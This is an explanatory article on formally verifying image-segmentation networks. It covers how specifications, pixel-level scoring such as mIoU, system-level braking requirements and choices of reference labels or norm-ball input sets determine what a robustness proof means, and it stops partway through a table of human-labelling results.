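# How the specification decides what a robustness proof means: defining attacks and scoring robustness for image segmentation

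## What a verification result says about a segmentation network

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves on every input in a given set. Ordinary testing runs the network on a sample of inputs and counts the mistakes. It can reveal faults but never rule them out, because a camera could produce far too many images to try them all. A small change to an image, sometimes too faint for a person to notice, can drastically change a network's output, and much of the verification work on images responds to this known weakness.

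Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Engineers use it in medical imaging and automated driving, where they would like a proof that the network will not fail under disturbances such as a little sensor noise or a change of light. Such a proof covers only the inputs and behaviour that someone specified beforehand.

### The verification problem and its three answers

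A verification problem consists of a network $N$ and a specification, which is a pair of conditions. One condition fixes the input set $\mathcal{X}$, meaning all the inputs that the claim covers. The other is the output property, which fixes the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the problem as an implication that must hold for every $x$:

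$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

For a network that gives one label to a whole image, the input set is usually a norm ball, which contains every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given image $x_0$, measured on pixel values. The output property is usually that the desired label keeps the highest score throughout the ball. Together these define local robustness, which dominates the literature partly because people can write it down. Ideally, one would verify that the network recognises a dog as a dog, but Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone able to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network.

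A verifier, the program that works on the problem, returns one of three answers:

- *Verified*: the output property holds for every member of the input set.
- *Counterexample*: here is a member of the input set on which the property fails.
- *Unknown*: the verifier reached no conclusion.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "verified" result has no such simple check. Its value depends on the verifier being sound, meaning it reports a property as true only when the property is true. The rules of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof and a valid counterexample each earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. When two tools disagreed, the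 organisers put the burden of proof on the one that claimed a violation.

The competition's specification files describe counterexamples, so "unsat" (no such input exists) is the good result and "sat" is the bad one. An "unsat" result is not always a proof, however. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, estimates its output bounds from sampled points and can return "unsat" when those bounds contain no violation. Such results are unsound, according to the tool's own description.

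A verifier can return "unknown" even when the property is true. The exact reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network produces from the input set, usually takes too much computation to find, so most fast verifiers compute a larger, simpler set that contains it. If this larger set lies inside $\mathcal{Y}$, so does the exact one, and the property is proved. If part of it lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$, the network may never produce any of the outputs in that part, so this result doesn't settle whether the property holds.

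A toy example shows the effect. An image has two pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each pixel can vary by up to 0.04. A small network computes the sum of the two pixels and the first minus the second, then adds the results. Its output is always twice the first pixel, so it lies between 1.12 and 1.28, and the property "the output exceeds 1.1" is true. A verifier that tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step computes a range of 1.02 to 1.18 for the sum and 0.02 to 0.18 for the difference. Adding these ranges gives an output between 1.04 and 1.36. Since 1.04 is below 1.1, the verifier returns "unknown". The output range is too wide because the separate ranges don't record that a brighter second pixel raises the sum by exactly as much as it lowers the difference.

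*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, interval bound propagation, as the fastest and loosest of its family. Tighter methods replace the intervals with linear bounds that keep some of the lost relations. All of these methods are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to prove a property that is true. Complete verifiers settle every case if given enough time, often by splitting the problem into smaller pieces on which the fast bounds suffice. In practice they run out of time on large networks, so they can also end without an answer. SuperSimple, the competition's deliberately minimal entrant, is a basic example of the incomplete approach. It first follows the network's gradients to search for a counterexample, then tries two kinds of linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the matter. An "unknown"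 result means that the tool could not decide, so the network may or may not have the property.

### Masks and the scores people give them

A segmentation network does not output labels directly. For an image of height $h$ and width $w$ and a list of $L$ classes, it computes one number, called a logit, for each pixel and each class. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, define the label of a pixel as the class with the largest logit there:

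$$\text{mask}(i,j) = \arg\max_{\ell}\; y(i,j,\ell)$$

The resulting grid of labels is the mask. A pixel's label changes only when another class's logit exceeds the leading class's, so a perturbation (a change that the specification allows) can shift every logit without changing the mask.

Verifying a segmentation network differs from verifying an ordinary classifier in the number of outputs. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, uses the example of a modest 128 by 128 pixel image with 11 classes, which yields 180,224 logits. To prove that no pixel changes its label, a verifier must show that the leading class at each of the 16,384 pixels stays ahead of the other ten over the whole input set, which takes 163,840 comparisons. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021)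 introduced robustness verification for such networks, building on the methods for classifiers.

A mask can also be partly right, which a single label cannot. Three scores are in common use, and all of them compare the output with a reference mask, normally one that a person has drawn. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose labels agree. Intersection over union, or IoU, concerns one class: it divides the number of pixels that have this class in both masks by the number that have it in at least one. The mean IoU, or mIoU, averages this figure over the classes. In the notation of *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014), where $n_{ij}$ counts the pixels of class $i$ that the network labels $j$, $t_i$ counts all pixels of class $i$, and $K$ is the number of classes,

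$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

Consider a reference mask of ten pixels, eight of road (R) and two of pedestrian (P):

```
R R R R R
R R R P P
```

Three faulty outputs receive these scores:

| Output | Pixel accuracy | IoU, road | IoU, pedestrian | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian pixel labelled road | 0.90 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
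| One road pixel labelled pedestrian | 0.90 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Everything labelled road | 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0/2 = 0.00 | 0.40 |

The last output misses every pedestrian pixel but still labels 80 percent of the pixels correctly. *A Modelling and Evaluation Framework for EuroCrops-Driven Sentinel-2 Crop Segmentation* (2026) relies mainly on mIoU because frequent classes and background can dominate pixel accuracy. The first two rows each contain one wrong pixel, but mIoU falls more for the missed pedestrian pixel than for the falsely predicted one.

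mIoU has blind spots too. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* includes a test in which reference masks were shrunk by a factor of eight and enlarged again, which destroys thin structures, and the result still reached an mIoU of 96.4 percent against the originals. Rare or absent classes cause a different difficulty. The traditional score pools all the pixels of a dataset before dividing, whereas a verifier usually works on one image at a time, and a single image may contain no pedestrian at all. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) gives a class no value for an image whose reference mask lacks it, even if the network predicts it there. Suppose that all ten pixels above were road and the network labelled one of them pedestrian. Under this rule the mIoU of the image is 0.90. If the invented pedestrian counts as a class with an IoU of zero, it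 is 0.45. A bound on worst-case mIoU therefore needs its averaging rule stated alongside it.

### Ways of obtaining a guarantee

Researchers use five main methods to obtain a guarantee for such a network. Solvers translate the network and the negation of the property into one system of constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property is proved. Reachability methods pass the whole input set through the network layer by layer and check whether the resulting set satisfies the output property. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so any pixel whose leading class is far enough ahead keeps its label. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and certifies the most common label. Conformal inference samples allowed images and uses the spread of their outputs to build a set that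 will contain the output for another image drawn the same way, with a chosen probability. Smoothing and conformal inference work on larger networks, but their guarantees hold only with some probability.

Network size is the main reason for accepting that trade-off. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that the running time of formal methods usually grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers, and that competitions had so far included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. VeriVITAL reports that two deterministic tools ran out of memory on a set of segmentation models with 5.5 to 65.9 million parameters. For a network of practical size, the choice of method therefore limits which kind of statement can be made.

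### One network, opposite verdicts

Changing the specification can reverse the verdict even when the computation is easy. Suppose a network calls an image bright if the mean of its pixels exceeds 0.5. The earlier two-pixel image, (0.6, 0.5), has a mean of 0.55, so the network calls it bright. Three engineers use the same output property, that the image stays bright, but choose different input sets.

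The first lets each pixel change by up to 0.04, independently of the other. The worst case darkens both pixels by the full 0.04, to (0.56, 0.46), which gives a mean of 0.51, so the property is verified.

The second allows a larger change, up to 0.08, but to only one pixel. Darkening any one pixel lowers the mean by at most 0.04, so the mean again stays at or above 0.51 and the property is verified.

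The third covers a dimmer lamp, which lowers both pixels by the same amount, up to 0.06. At 0.06, the image becomes (0.54, 0.44). Its mean is 0.49, so the network no longer classifies it as bright, and the verifier returns a counterexample.

All three verdicts are correct, and all three are about the same network. The specifications can't be ranked by severity from their limits alone, because the limits apply to different quantities. The network passes with a limit of 0.08 and fails with a limit of 0.06. The third set is in one sense the smallest, since its images form a single line from the original to the dimmest version, while the first set fills a square. But the line leaves the square at a dimming of 0.04, and the failures begin outside it, at 0.05. The outcome also depends on the output property. If the third engineer had required only that the mean move by less than 0.07, the same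 dimming would have passed.

Even a small tolerance on the input set can change the result. If the lamp can dim the pixels by at most 0.049, the lowest mean is 0.501 and the property holds. But a checker that allows errors of 0.001 in the pixel values would still accept the image (0.55, 0.45) as a counterexample, because its mean of exactly 0.5 does not count as bright. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed such a tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers would in principle be correct. Since 2026, a submitted counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set. The organisers kept a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ on the output, because different software can compute slightly different outputs for the same network. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance still earns full points, but it cannot overturn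 another tool's proof.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write that verification is "most meaningful when performed with high-quality formal specifications". In their scheme, a verifier takes a system $S$, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\Phi$, and returns either a proof that $S$ combined with $E$ satisfies $\Phi$ or a counterexample. For a segmentation network, $S$ is the network, $E$ is the input set, and $\Phi$ is the output property. The three engineers agreed on $S$ and $\Phi$ but not on $E$.

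Good choices of $E$ and $\Phi$ are hard to find for perception. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify a task that imitates human sight, but the system that contains the network often has a clear requirement. Their example is an emergency braking system, which must keep the distance to any obstacle above a minimum whenever the vehicle is moving. Not every misclassified input threatens that distance. One can derive constraints on the network's input images from the braking requirement, but they say such constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network. They also sketch a form of robustness that compares scenes by their contents, with a renderer producing the pixels.

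## Stating what counts as a failure

### Starting from the braking system

A wrong pixel harms a car's passengers only if it changes what the car does. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, therefore define failure for the whole vehicle before they look at the network. Their example is again the emergency braking system. A camera sends images to a neural network that detects obstacles, and a controller uses the detections, together with speed and distance, to decide when to brake. The vehicle must always stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle ahead. In signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that vary over time, this requirement is

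$$G_{[0,T]}\left(\lVert x_{\text{ego}} - x_{\text{obs}} \rVert_2 \ge 2\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{ego}}$ and $x_{\text{obs}}$ are the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle, and $G_{[0,T]}$ means "at every moment from 0 to $T$". Neither pixels nor labels appear in the formula.

Checking it directly would mean combining every driving situation with every picture the camera could take, and a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible values. Dreossi and colleagues first take the network out of the problem. They analyse the vehicle with an imaginary network that classifies every image correctly, and call the situations in which the vehicle then meets the requirement $U^+$. They repeat the analysis with a network that gets every image wrong, which gives a smaller set $U^-$. The difference between the two sets is the region of uncertainty:

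$$U_{\text{ROU}} = U^+ \setminus U^-$$

The vehicle is safe inside $U^-$ even with the worst network and unsafe outside $U^+$ even with a perfect one, so the network's errors can decide the outcome only in the region between them. This assumes that an always-wrong network is the worst case, which might not hold for a controller that reacts badly to flickering detections.

To see how the region arises, suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s², its camera can detect a stationary obstacle up to 60 metres away, and its radar detects any obstacle within 20 metres. Including the 2-metre margin, the car needs 8.25 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 27 metres from 20 m/s.

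| Speed | Obstacle appears at | Perfect network | Always-wrong network | Can the network's errors matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 40 m | stops in time | stops in time | No |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | stops in time | stops too late | Yes |
| 20 m/s | 24 m | stops too late | stops too late | No |

Only the middle row lies in the region of uncertainty. An analysis tool then searches this region's images for misclassifications and passes them back to the system-level verifier, which checks whether any of them leads to a violation. Dreossi and colleagues tried this on synthetic road scenes, varying the distance of the car ahead, its sideways position and the brightness. Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, missed the car in several scenes. An accuracy score would count two of these errors equally, even though in one scene the car was too far away to be a hazard, and in the other it was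 driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that missing it could break the requirement.

Distance alone does not separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, had earlier simulated a braking system in more detail, with "no collision" as the requirement. Radar covered the first 30 metres, and the controller used the camera only beyond that. The car ahead stood still. They fed misclassified images into the simulation at various starting speeds and distances:

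| Starting speed | Starting distance | Result of missing the car |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | no collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | no collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | no collision |

Missing a car at 56 metres led to a crash, but missing one at 35 metres did not. In the 27 mph case, moving the car ahead to the side of the road let the network recognise it, and the vehicle then avoided it. A second network missed a car 4.88 metres away, but this made no difference because the controller relied on the radar at that distance. The vehicle hit the car from 4 mph upwards, as it would have with perfect classification. These simulations find harmful errors by sampling, so they cannot show that none remain.

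The choice of requirement also means that some errors don't count as failures. Unneeded braking never brings the vehicle closer to an obstacle ahead, so a network that falsely detects obstacles everywhere can still meet the 2-metre rule. An engineer who wants to prevent sudden stops in traffic needs a second requirement, under which a different set of errors counts as failures.

### Which pixel errors matter

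The networks in the braking studies give one answer per image. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so someone has to decide which groups of wrong pixels could mislead the controller. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) bases this decision on the size of the error, its position relative to object borders, and its place in the image.

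An engineer can use the camera's geometry to work out how large a cluster of wrong pixels must be to matter. In their example, an image 1,080 pixels high covers 10 metres of height at a distance of 50 metres, so one pixel covers about 0.93 centimetres, far too little to hide a pedestrian. If the smallest obstacle the car must avoid is 30 centimetres tall, it spans about 32 pixels at 50 metres and more when nearer.

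Errors at the border of an object are often harmless, provided that the software that plans the car's path keeps a large enough safety buffer around every object. The correct label there is uncertain anyway. Errors in the vehicle's path deserve more weight than the same number elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. Ignore wrong pixels outside a critical region of the image.
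2. Ignore a wrong pixel on the edge of an object if the network gave it the class on the other side of that edge.
3. Slide a square window over the image, and report "unsafe" if the share of remaining wrong pixels in any window reaches a threshold.

The third step has to include windows larger than the minimum size. If only the four corners of a 3 by 3 block are wrong, each 2 by 2 window in it contains one wrong pixel, so the share of wrong pixels is 0.25. The share for the full block is 4/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.4, the small windows pass and the full block fails.

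They tried the procedure on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with windows of at least 20 by 20 pixels and a threshold of one half. It labeled an image with a pixel accuracy of about 86 percent unsafe and one with about 84 percent safe. They present only these two images, which show that accuracy can rank an unsafe image above a safe one but not how often it does. The fixed critical region is also a risky simplification, since a pedestrian at the side of the image may be about to step into the road.

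Errors on some classes can also matter more than errors on others. Cheng and colleagues weight all mistakes equally but allow for weights that depend on the class. *IDD-AW* (2023), which introduces a dataset of driving scenes in bad weather, proposes Safe-mIoU, a variant of mIoU that prioritizes errors on safety-critical classes such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs.

Decisions like these turn a braking requirement into an output property for the network. For example, the property might be that fewer than half the pixels are wrong in every 20 by 20 window in the vehicle's path. Linking this property to the braking requirement still takes an engineering argument, because a proof about pixels does not cover the controller or the brakes.

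### The three parts of an attack

The output property is one half of a specification. The other half, the input set, combines two separate choices, which Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, keep apart. They define an attack on a model $f$ at an input $x$ as a search for another input $x^*$ that meets three constraints:

1. *Admissibility*: $x^* \in \tilde{X}$, where $\tilde{X}$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use at all.
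2. *Distance*: $D(\mu(x, x^*), \alpha)$, which usually means that $x^*$ is no further than $\alpha$ from $x$ according to some measure $\mu$.
3. *Target behaviour*: $A(x, x^*, \beta)$, which holds if the attacker has changed the model's behaviour in the intended way, by at least $\beta$.

If some $x^*$ meets all three constraints, the model fails at $x$. A verifier tries to prove that no such $x^*$ exists. Its input set consists of the inputs that meet the first two constraints, and its output property is the negation of the third.

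Two well-known attacks fit this form. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes a network output a label of the attacker's choice. In 2017, Madry and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the one that produces the greatest loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label.

| | Szegedy and colleagues | Madry and colleagues |
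|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | $x + r \in [0,1]^m$ (valid pixel values) | $x + \delta \in \mathbb{R}^d$ (any values) |
| Distance | $\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \alpha$ | $\delta \in S$, for example $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$ |
| Target behaviour | $f(x+r) = y$, the attacker's label | $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \ge \beta$, with $y$ the correct label |
| The attacker seeks | the smallest $\alpha$ | the largest $\beta$ |

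In the last column, $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The norm $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel.

Each part affects the result separately. Take again the image with pixels (0.6, 0.5) and the network that calls an image bright if its mean exceeds 0.5. An attacker in the style of Szegedy and colleagues wants the label "not bright". The cheapest way is to darken both pixels by 0.05, a change with a norm of 0.071. Altering one part of the definition at a time gives other answers:

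| Change to the definition | Part altered | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.071 |
| Only the first pixel may change | Admissibility | 0.100 |
| Measure the largest change to any pixel | Distance | 0.050 |
| The mean must fall to 0.45 | Target behaviour | 0.141 |

With the earlier limit of 0.04 per pixel, an attack in the style of Madry and colleagues fails if $\beta$ is set to a value that only a wrong label reaches.

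None of the three constraints involves the attacker's knowledge of the network. That knowledge affects how easily an attacker finds a suitable $x^*$, but not whether such an $x^*$ exists, so a proof that none exists covers both attackers who can read the network's parameters and those who can only submit images and see the labels.

The braking requirement fits the same form. The attacker chooses a scene instead of pixel values, as in the scene-based robustness that Seshia and colleagues sketch. The target behaviour is that the whole vehicle violates the requirement. For a network considered alone, the target behaviour has to refer to wrong labels, so we must decide what to compare the labels with.

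### Three definitions of adversarial error

The classifier's label for an altered image can be compared with three possible references, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions of failure in the literature by the reference they use. Let $h(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to an image $x$, $c(x)$ the true label, and $x'$ an altered version of $x$.

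| Definition | $x'$ counts as an error if | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $h(x') \ne h(x)$ | none |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \ne c(x)$ | that of the original image |
| Error region | $h(x') \ne c(x')$ | that of every altered image |

Each definition yields a risk, which is the probability that an image drawn at random from a distribution $D$ has at least one erroneous version within distance $r$. For the error region it is

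$$\text{Risk}_r^{\text{ER}}(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\exists\, x' \in \text{Ball}_r(x) : h(x') \ne c(x')\right]$$

Substituting each of the other two conditions gives the corresponding risk. When $r = 0$, there is no attack, so the error-region and corrupted-instance risks equal the ordinary error rate, but the prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier, however bad.

Two assumptions connect the definitions. Initial correctness means that the classifier labels the original image correctly, $h(x) = c(x)$, which makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent. Truth proximity means that the alteration leaves the true label unchanged, $c(x') = c(x)$, which makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions equivalent. When both assumptions hold, all three definitions agree. Both usually hold when the network recognises the dog in a photograph and the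 added noise is too faint to see.

Without truth proximity, even a perfect classifier can be scored as non-robust. If $h$ and $c$ are the same function, no altered image is misclassified, so the error-region risk is zero. But some small alterations may change the true label, and the other two definitions count it as an error when a perfect classifier changes its answer to match. In segmentation, this happens when a pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, which changes the true labels along the pedestrian's outline. A network that predicts the new labels exactly would fail a test that requires every pixel to keep its label.

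The opposite problem is a classifier that looks robust because it fails to react when the true answer changes. Diochnos and colleagues study it with strings of random bits. Suppose that a string is truly positive if five particular bits are all 1, but the classifier requires those five and 95 others. The classifier labels nearly every random string negative, and changing its answer takes about 50 bit flips on average. Changing the true answer to positive takes only two or three flips on average, and the classifier still returns "negative", which is now wrong. By their formulas, the average distance to an error is 50 flips under prediction change and at most 6 under the error-region definition. These results do not carry over to photographs, but they show that the definitions can differ by a large factor even in a simple problem.

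Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, since it is the only one that guarantees an actual misclassification. A verifier can rarely use it directly, because an input set usually contains too many images to label, so $c(x')$ is unknown for almost all of them. Verifiers usually compare $h(x')$ with $h(x)$ or $c(x)$ instead and include only alterations that people judge to leave the true labels unchanged, so the proof depends on that judgement.

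### The same attack measured against two masks

In segmentation, these definitions apply to each pixel, and initial correctness almost never holds for a whole image. Consider again a scene with eight pixels of road (R) and two of pedestrian (P). The network misses the pedestrian from the start, and the attack then turns one correct road pixel into a pedestrian:

```
Annotation     Clean prediction   Prediction under attack
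R R R R R      R R R R R          P R R R R
R R R P P      R R R R R          R R R R R
```

After the attack, nine of the ten pixels keep their label from the clean prediction, the network's output on the unaltered image, so the stability is 90 percent. Only seven match the annotation, so the pixel accuracy is 70 percent. The difference comes from the two missed pedestrian pixels, which are wrong both before and after the attack. They are errors under corrupted instance but not under prediction change, so the totals are three and one.

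The error-region definition also gives three errors if the attack leaves the scene unchanged. But if the attack shifts the scene slightly to the right, half of the pedestrian leaves the picture and only the last pixel is still pedestrian. The same output then has two errors, the pixel wrongly labelled pedestrian and the remaining missed pedestrian pixel. In that case, the three definitions give one, three and two errors for the same mask.

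As long as the true labels stay fixed, a simple inequality links the two scores. If $a$ is the pixel accuracy on the clean image, $a'$ the accuracy under attack and $s$ the stability, then

$$a - (1-s) \;\le\; a' \;\le\; a + (1-s)$$

Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of pixels that change. It can rise, because a wrong pixel may change to the correct label. In the example, $a$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.9, so the accuracy under attack must lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and it is 0.7. A proved stability and the image's annotation are therefore enough to calculate a guaranteed accuracy without another proof. Counting the pixels that are both correct on the clean image and proved stable gives a guarantee at least as good.

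### Choosing the reference

Published work on segmentation uses both references, and Massena and colleagues remark that robustness in this field "is not clearly defined". Pal, Lee and Johnson (2023), in *Benchmark*, describe robust pixels as those that "maintain their correct classification" under attack, which makes the annotation the reference. Hashemi and colleagues call a pixel robust if its label equals the clean prediction under every allowed perturbation:

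$$\text{SSN}(x^{\text{adv}})(i,j) = \text{SSN}(x)(i,j)$$

Here SSN is the segmentation network and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is any image in the input set. The procedure for classifying pixels takes the image and the network as inputs and uses no annotation.

The definition in a paper does not always match its figures. Pal and colleagues also describe comparing the output with its "original counterpart", which suggests they mean the clean prediction, and their results support this reading. For networks that segment handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, they plot an average of more than 783.8 robust pixels. The same networks are about 97 percent accurate on the test data, so they get roughly 21 to 24 pixels wrong per image. If robust pixels had to be correct, the average could hardly exceed 763, unless the 100 images in the experiment were much easier than the rest. The plotted figures therefore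 probably measure stability, although a reader who relied on the written definition would take them for accuracy under attack.

The annotation is the better reference when the claim is about safety and labelled images are available, as in tests before deployment. A pedestrian whom the network always misses then counts as a failure. Massena and colleagues take this approach. They assign each pixel a robustness radius, which is the size of the smallest image change that can make the network misclassify it. A pixel that is misclassified from the start has a radius of zero. However, a score measured against the annotation mixes ordinary mistakes with the effect of the attack, so a low score may mean that the network is fragile or that it was inaccurate to begin with.

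Comparing the attacked prediction with the clean prediction isolates the effect of the attack and requires no labelling. But stability measured this way should never be the only evidence of quality, because a network that labels every pixel of every image as road has a stability of 100 percent under any attack. Reports of stability should also include the clean accuracy on the same images.

Some definitions combine the two. Cheng and colleagues measure what share of the pixels that are correct on the clean image a perturbation can make wrong. In the ten-pixel example, this share is one in eight. Massena and colleagues mention a threshold relative to clean performance, such as keeping at least half of the original accuracy. The example would pass, because its accuracy after the perturbation is 70 percent and the threshold is 40 percent. Both definitions still need an annotation.

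At run time no annotation exists, so the network's own output is usually the only reference. Massena and colleagues can compute certificates for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds, which is fast enough for use while a vehicle is driving. But without annotation, there is no way to check which pixels were wrong to begin with, so the certificates guarantee only stability. For monitoring, Cheng and colleagues suggest using labels derived from other sensors as the reference. These labels could reveal a pedestrian whom the camera network misses in every version of the image, although the other sensors also make mistakes.

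An attacker may already have altered the image that arrives at run time, so the network's output on it may differ from its output on the original. A stability proof can still help if the input set is a norm ball. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the image by at most $\epsilon$, the original lies within $\epsilon$ of the received image. If a proof shows that a pixel keeps its label throughout the $\epsilon$-ball around the received image, the network would have given that pixel the same label on the original. This argument fails for one-sided changes such as dimming. A set that contains only darker versions of the received image excludes the brighter original, so a run-time specification would also have to cover brightening.

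## Deciding which altered images still mean the same

Most robustness proofs rely on truth proximity, the assumption that the allowed alterations leave the true labels unchanged. Nobody can check this image by image, so someone has to choose a rule for deciding which images have the same meaning, and the most common is the norm ball.

### Why the norm ball became the usual rule

The error-region definition, which judges each altered image by its own true label, would need no such rule. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers found that kind of definition hard to work with and adopted a simpler one. They start from an image whose label they know and assume that every image within a distance $\epsilon$ shares that label. A verifier then needs only the image, its label and $\epsilon$.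 If the distance is the largest change to any pixel, the input set is a list of separate ranges, one per pixel value, which suits interval methods.

Researchers also used pixel norms partly out of habit. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. In about a fifth of the 27, researchers assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception. In half, they used the norms because other papers did, and in the rest they gave no justification.

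Sen and colleagues then tested the assumption. The family of norms in question is

$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where a larger $p$ gives more weight to the biggest individual changes. If one of these norms matched perception, each image would have a threshold distance at which the typical person starts to see a difference, whatever form the change takes. Participants looked at a photograph and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration until they could just notice it. The analysis kept the 42 people, out of 68, who passed every attention check.

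Two of the alterations to a photograph of a cat each changed 288 red values by the same amount $a$, so every norm in the family assigns them the same distance, $a \cdot 288^{1/p}$. People noticed the changes at a median of $a = 62$ on the 0 to 255 scale when they were scattered at random and at 37 when they were placed around the cat's eyes, a difference that no choice of $p$ can explain.

The experiment measured when people notice a change, which is a stricter test than a specification needs. A person can see that a photograph is darker and still label everything in it the same way. A specification should depend on whether the labels change, and the norm ball is a poor test of this because it includes some images whose labels change and excludes some whose labels stay the same.

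### Harmless changes outside the ball

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift can move an image a long way in pixel distance while being almost invisible to people. In the extreme case of a picture made of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel, which is the largest distance possible. Dimming every pixel by 10 grey levels out of 255 also takes an image outside a ball that allows changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, although the scene looks much the same.

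Norm balls also leave out nearly all other pictures of the same thing. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured distances between images in MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten-digit images. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, even the two most similar images of each digit differed at some pixel by clearly more than 0.05, the largest $\epsilon$ in the 2021 verification competition. By the paper's count, proofs for the neighbourhoods around all the training images would cover none of the test images.

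### Changed labels inside the ball

A larger ball would include more of the harmless changes, but also harmful ones. In a street scene of 2048 by 1024 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 40 pixels and differ from the road behind by half the brightness range. Painting road over the pedestrian changes 120 colour values by 0.5 each, so the distance in the 2-norm is $0.5\sqrt{120} \approx 5.5$. Dimming the whole image by a single grey level changes about 6.3 million values by 1/255 each, which gives a distance of about 9.8. Any ball around the image large enough to include this invisible dimming therefore also includes a version without the pedestrian.

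Limiting how much any pixel can change instead would rule out this edit. But on a dark road, a pedestrian might differ from the background by no more than 8 grey levels, so a limit of 8 levels would allow an edit that erases the pedestrian.

An *invariance-based* adversarial example is an altered image whose true label has changed while the network's label has stayed the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea with a network that can run backwards. Its last layer holds a score for each class and many other numbers that play no part in classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but received exactly the scores of the first, for all 1,000 classes.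 A gradient-based search produced the same kind of failure in ResNet-152, a standard classifier.

These changes had no size limit, so they did not show whether a norm ball could contain such images. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reported finding them inside norm balls. Networks trained to resist norm-bounded changes were more vulnerable to these images than ordinary networks were.

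#### What people saw inside certified balls

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often an image's label changes within distance limits that had counted as safe. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which researchers had made networks robust to large changes. For a given digit, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, then altered the original to resemble it as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

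Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the judges agreed on a new label.

| Largest change allowed to any pixel | How the image was made | Images with a new label |
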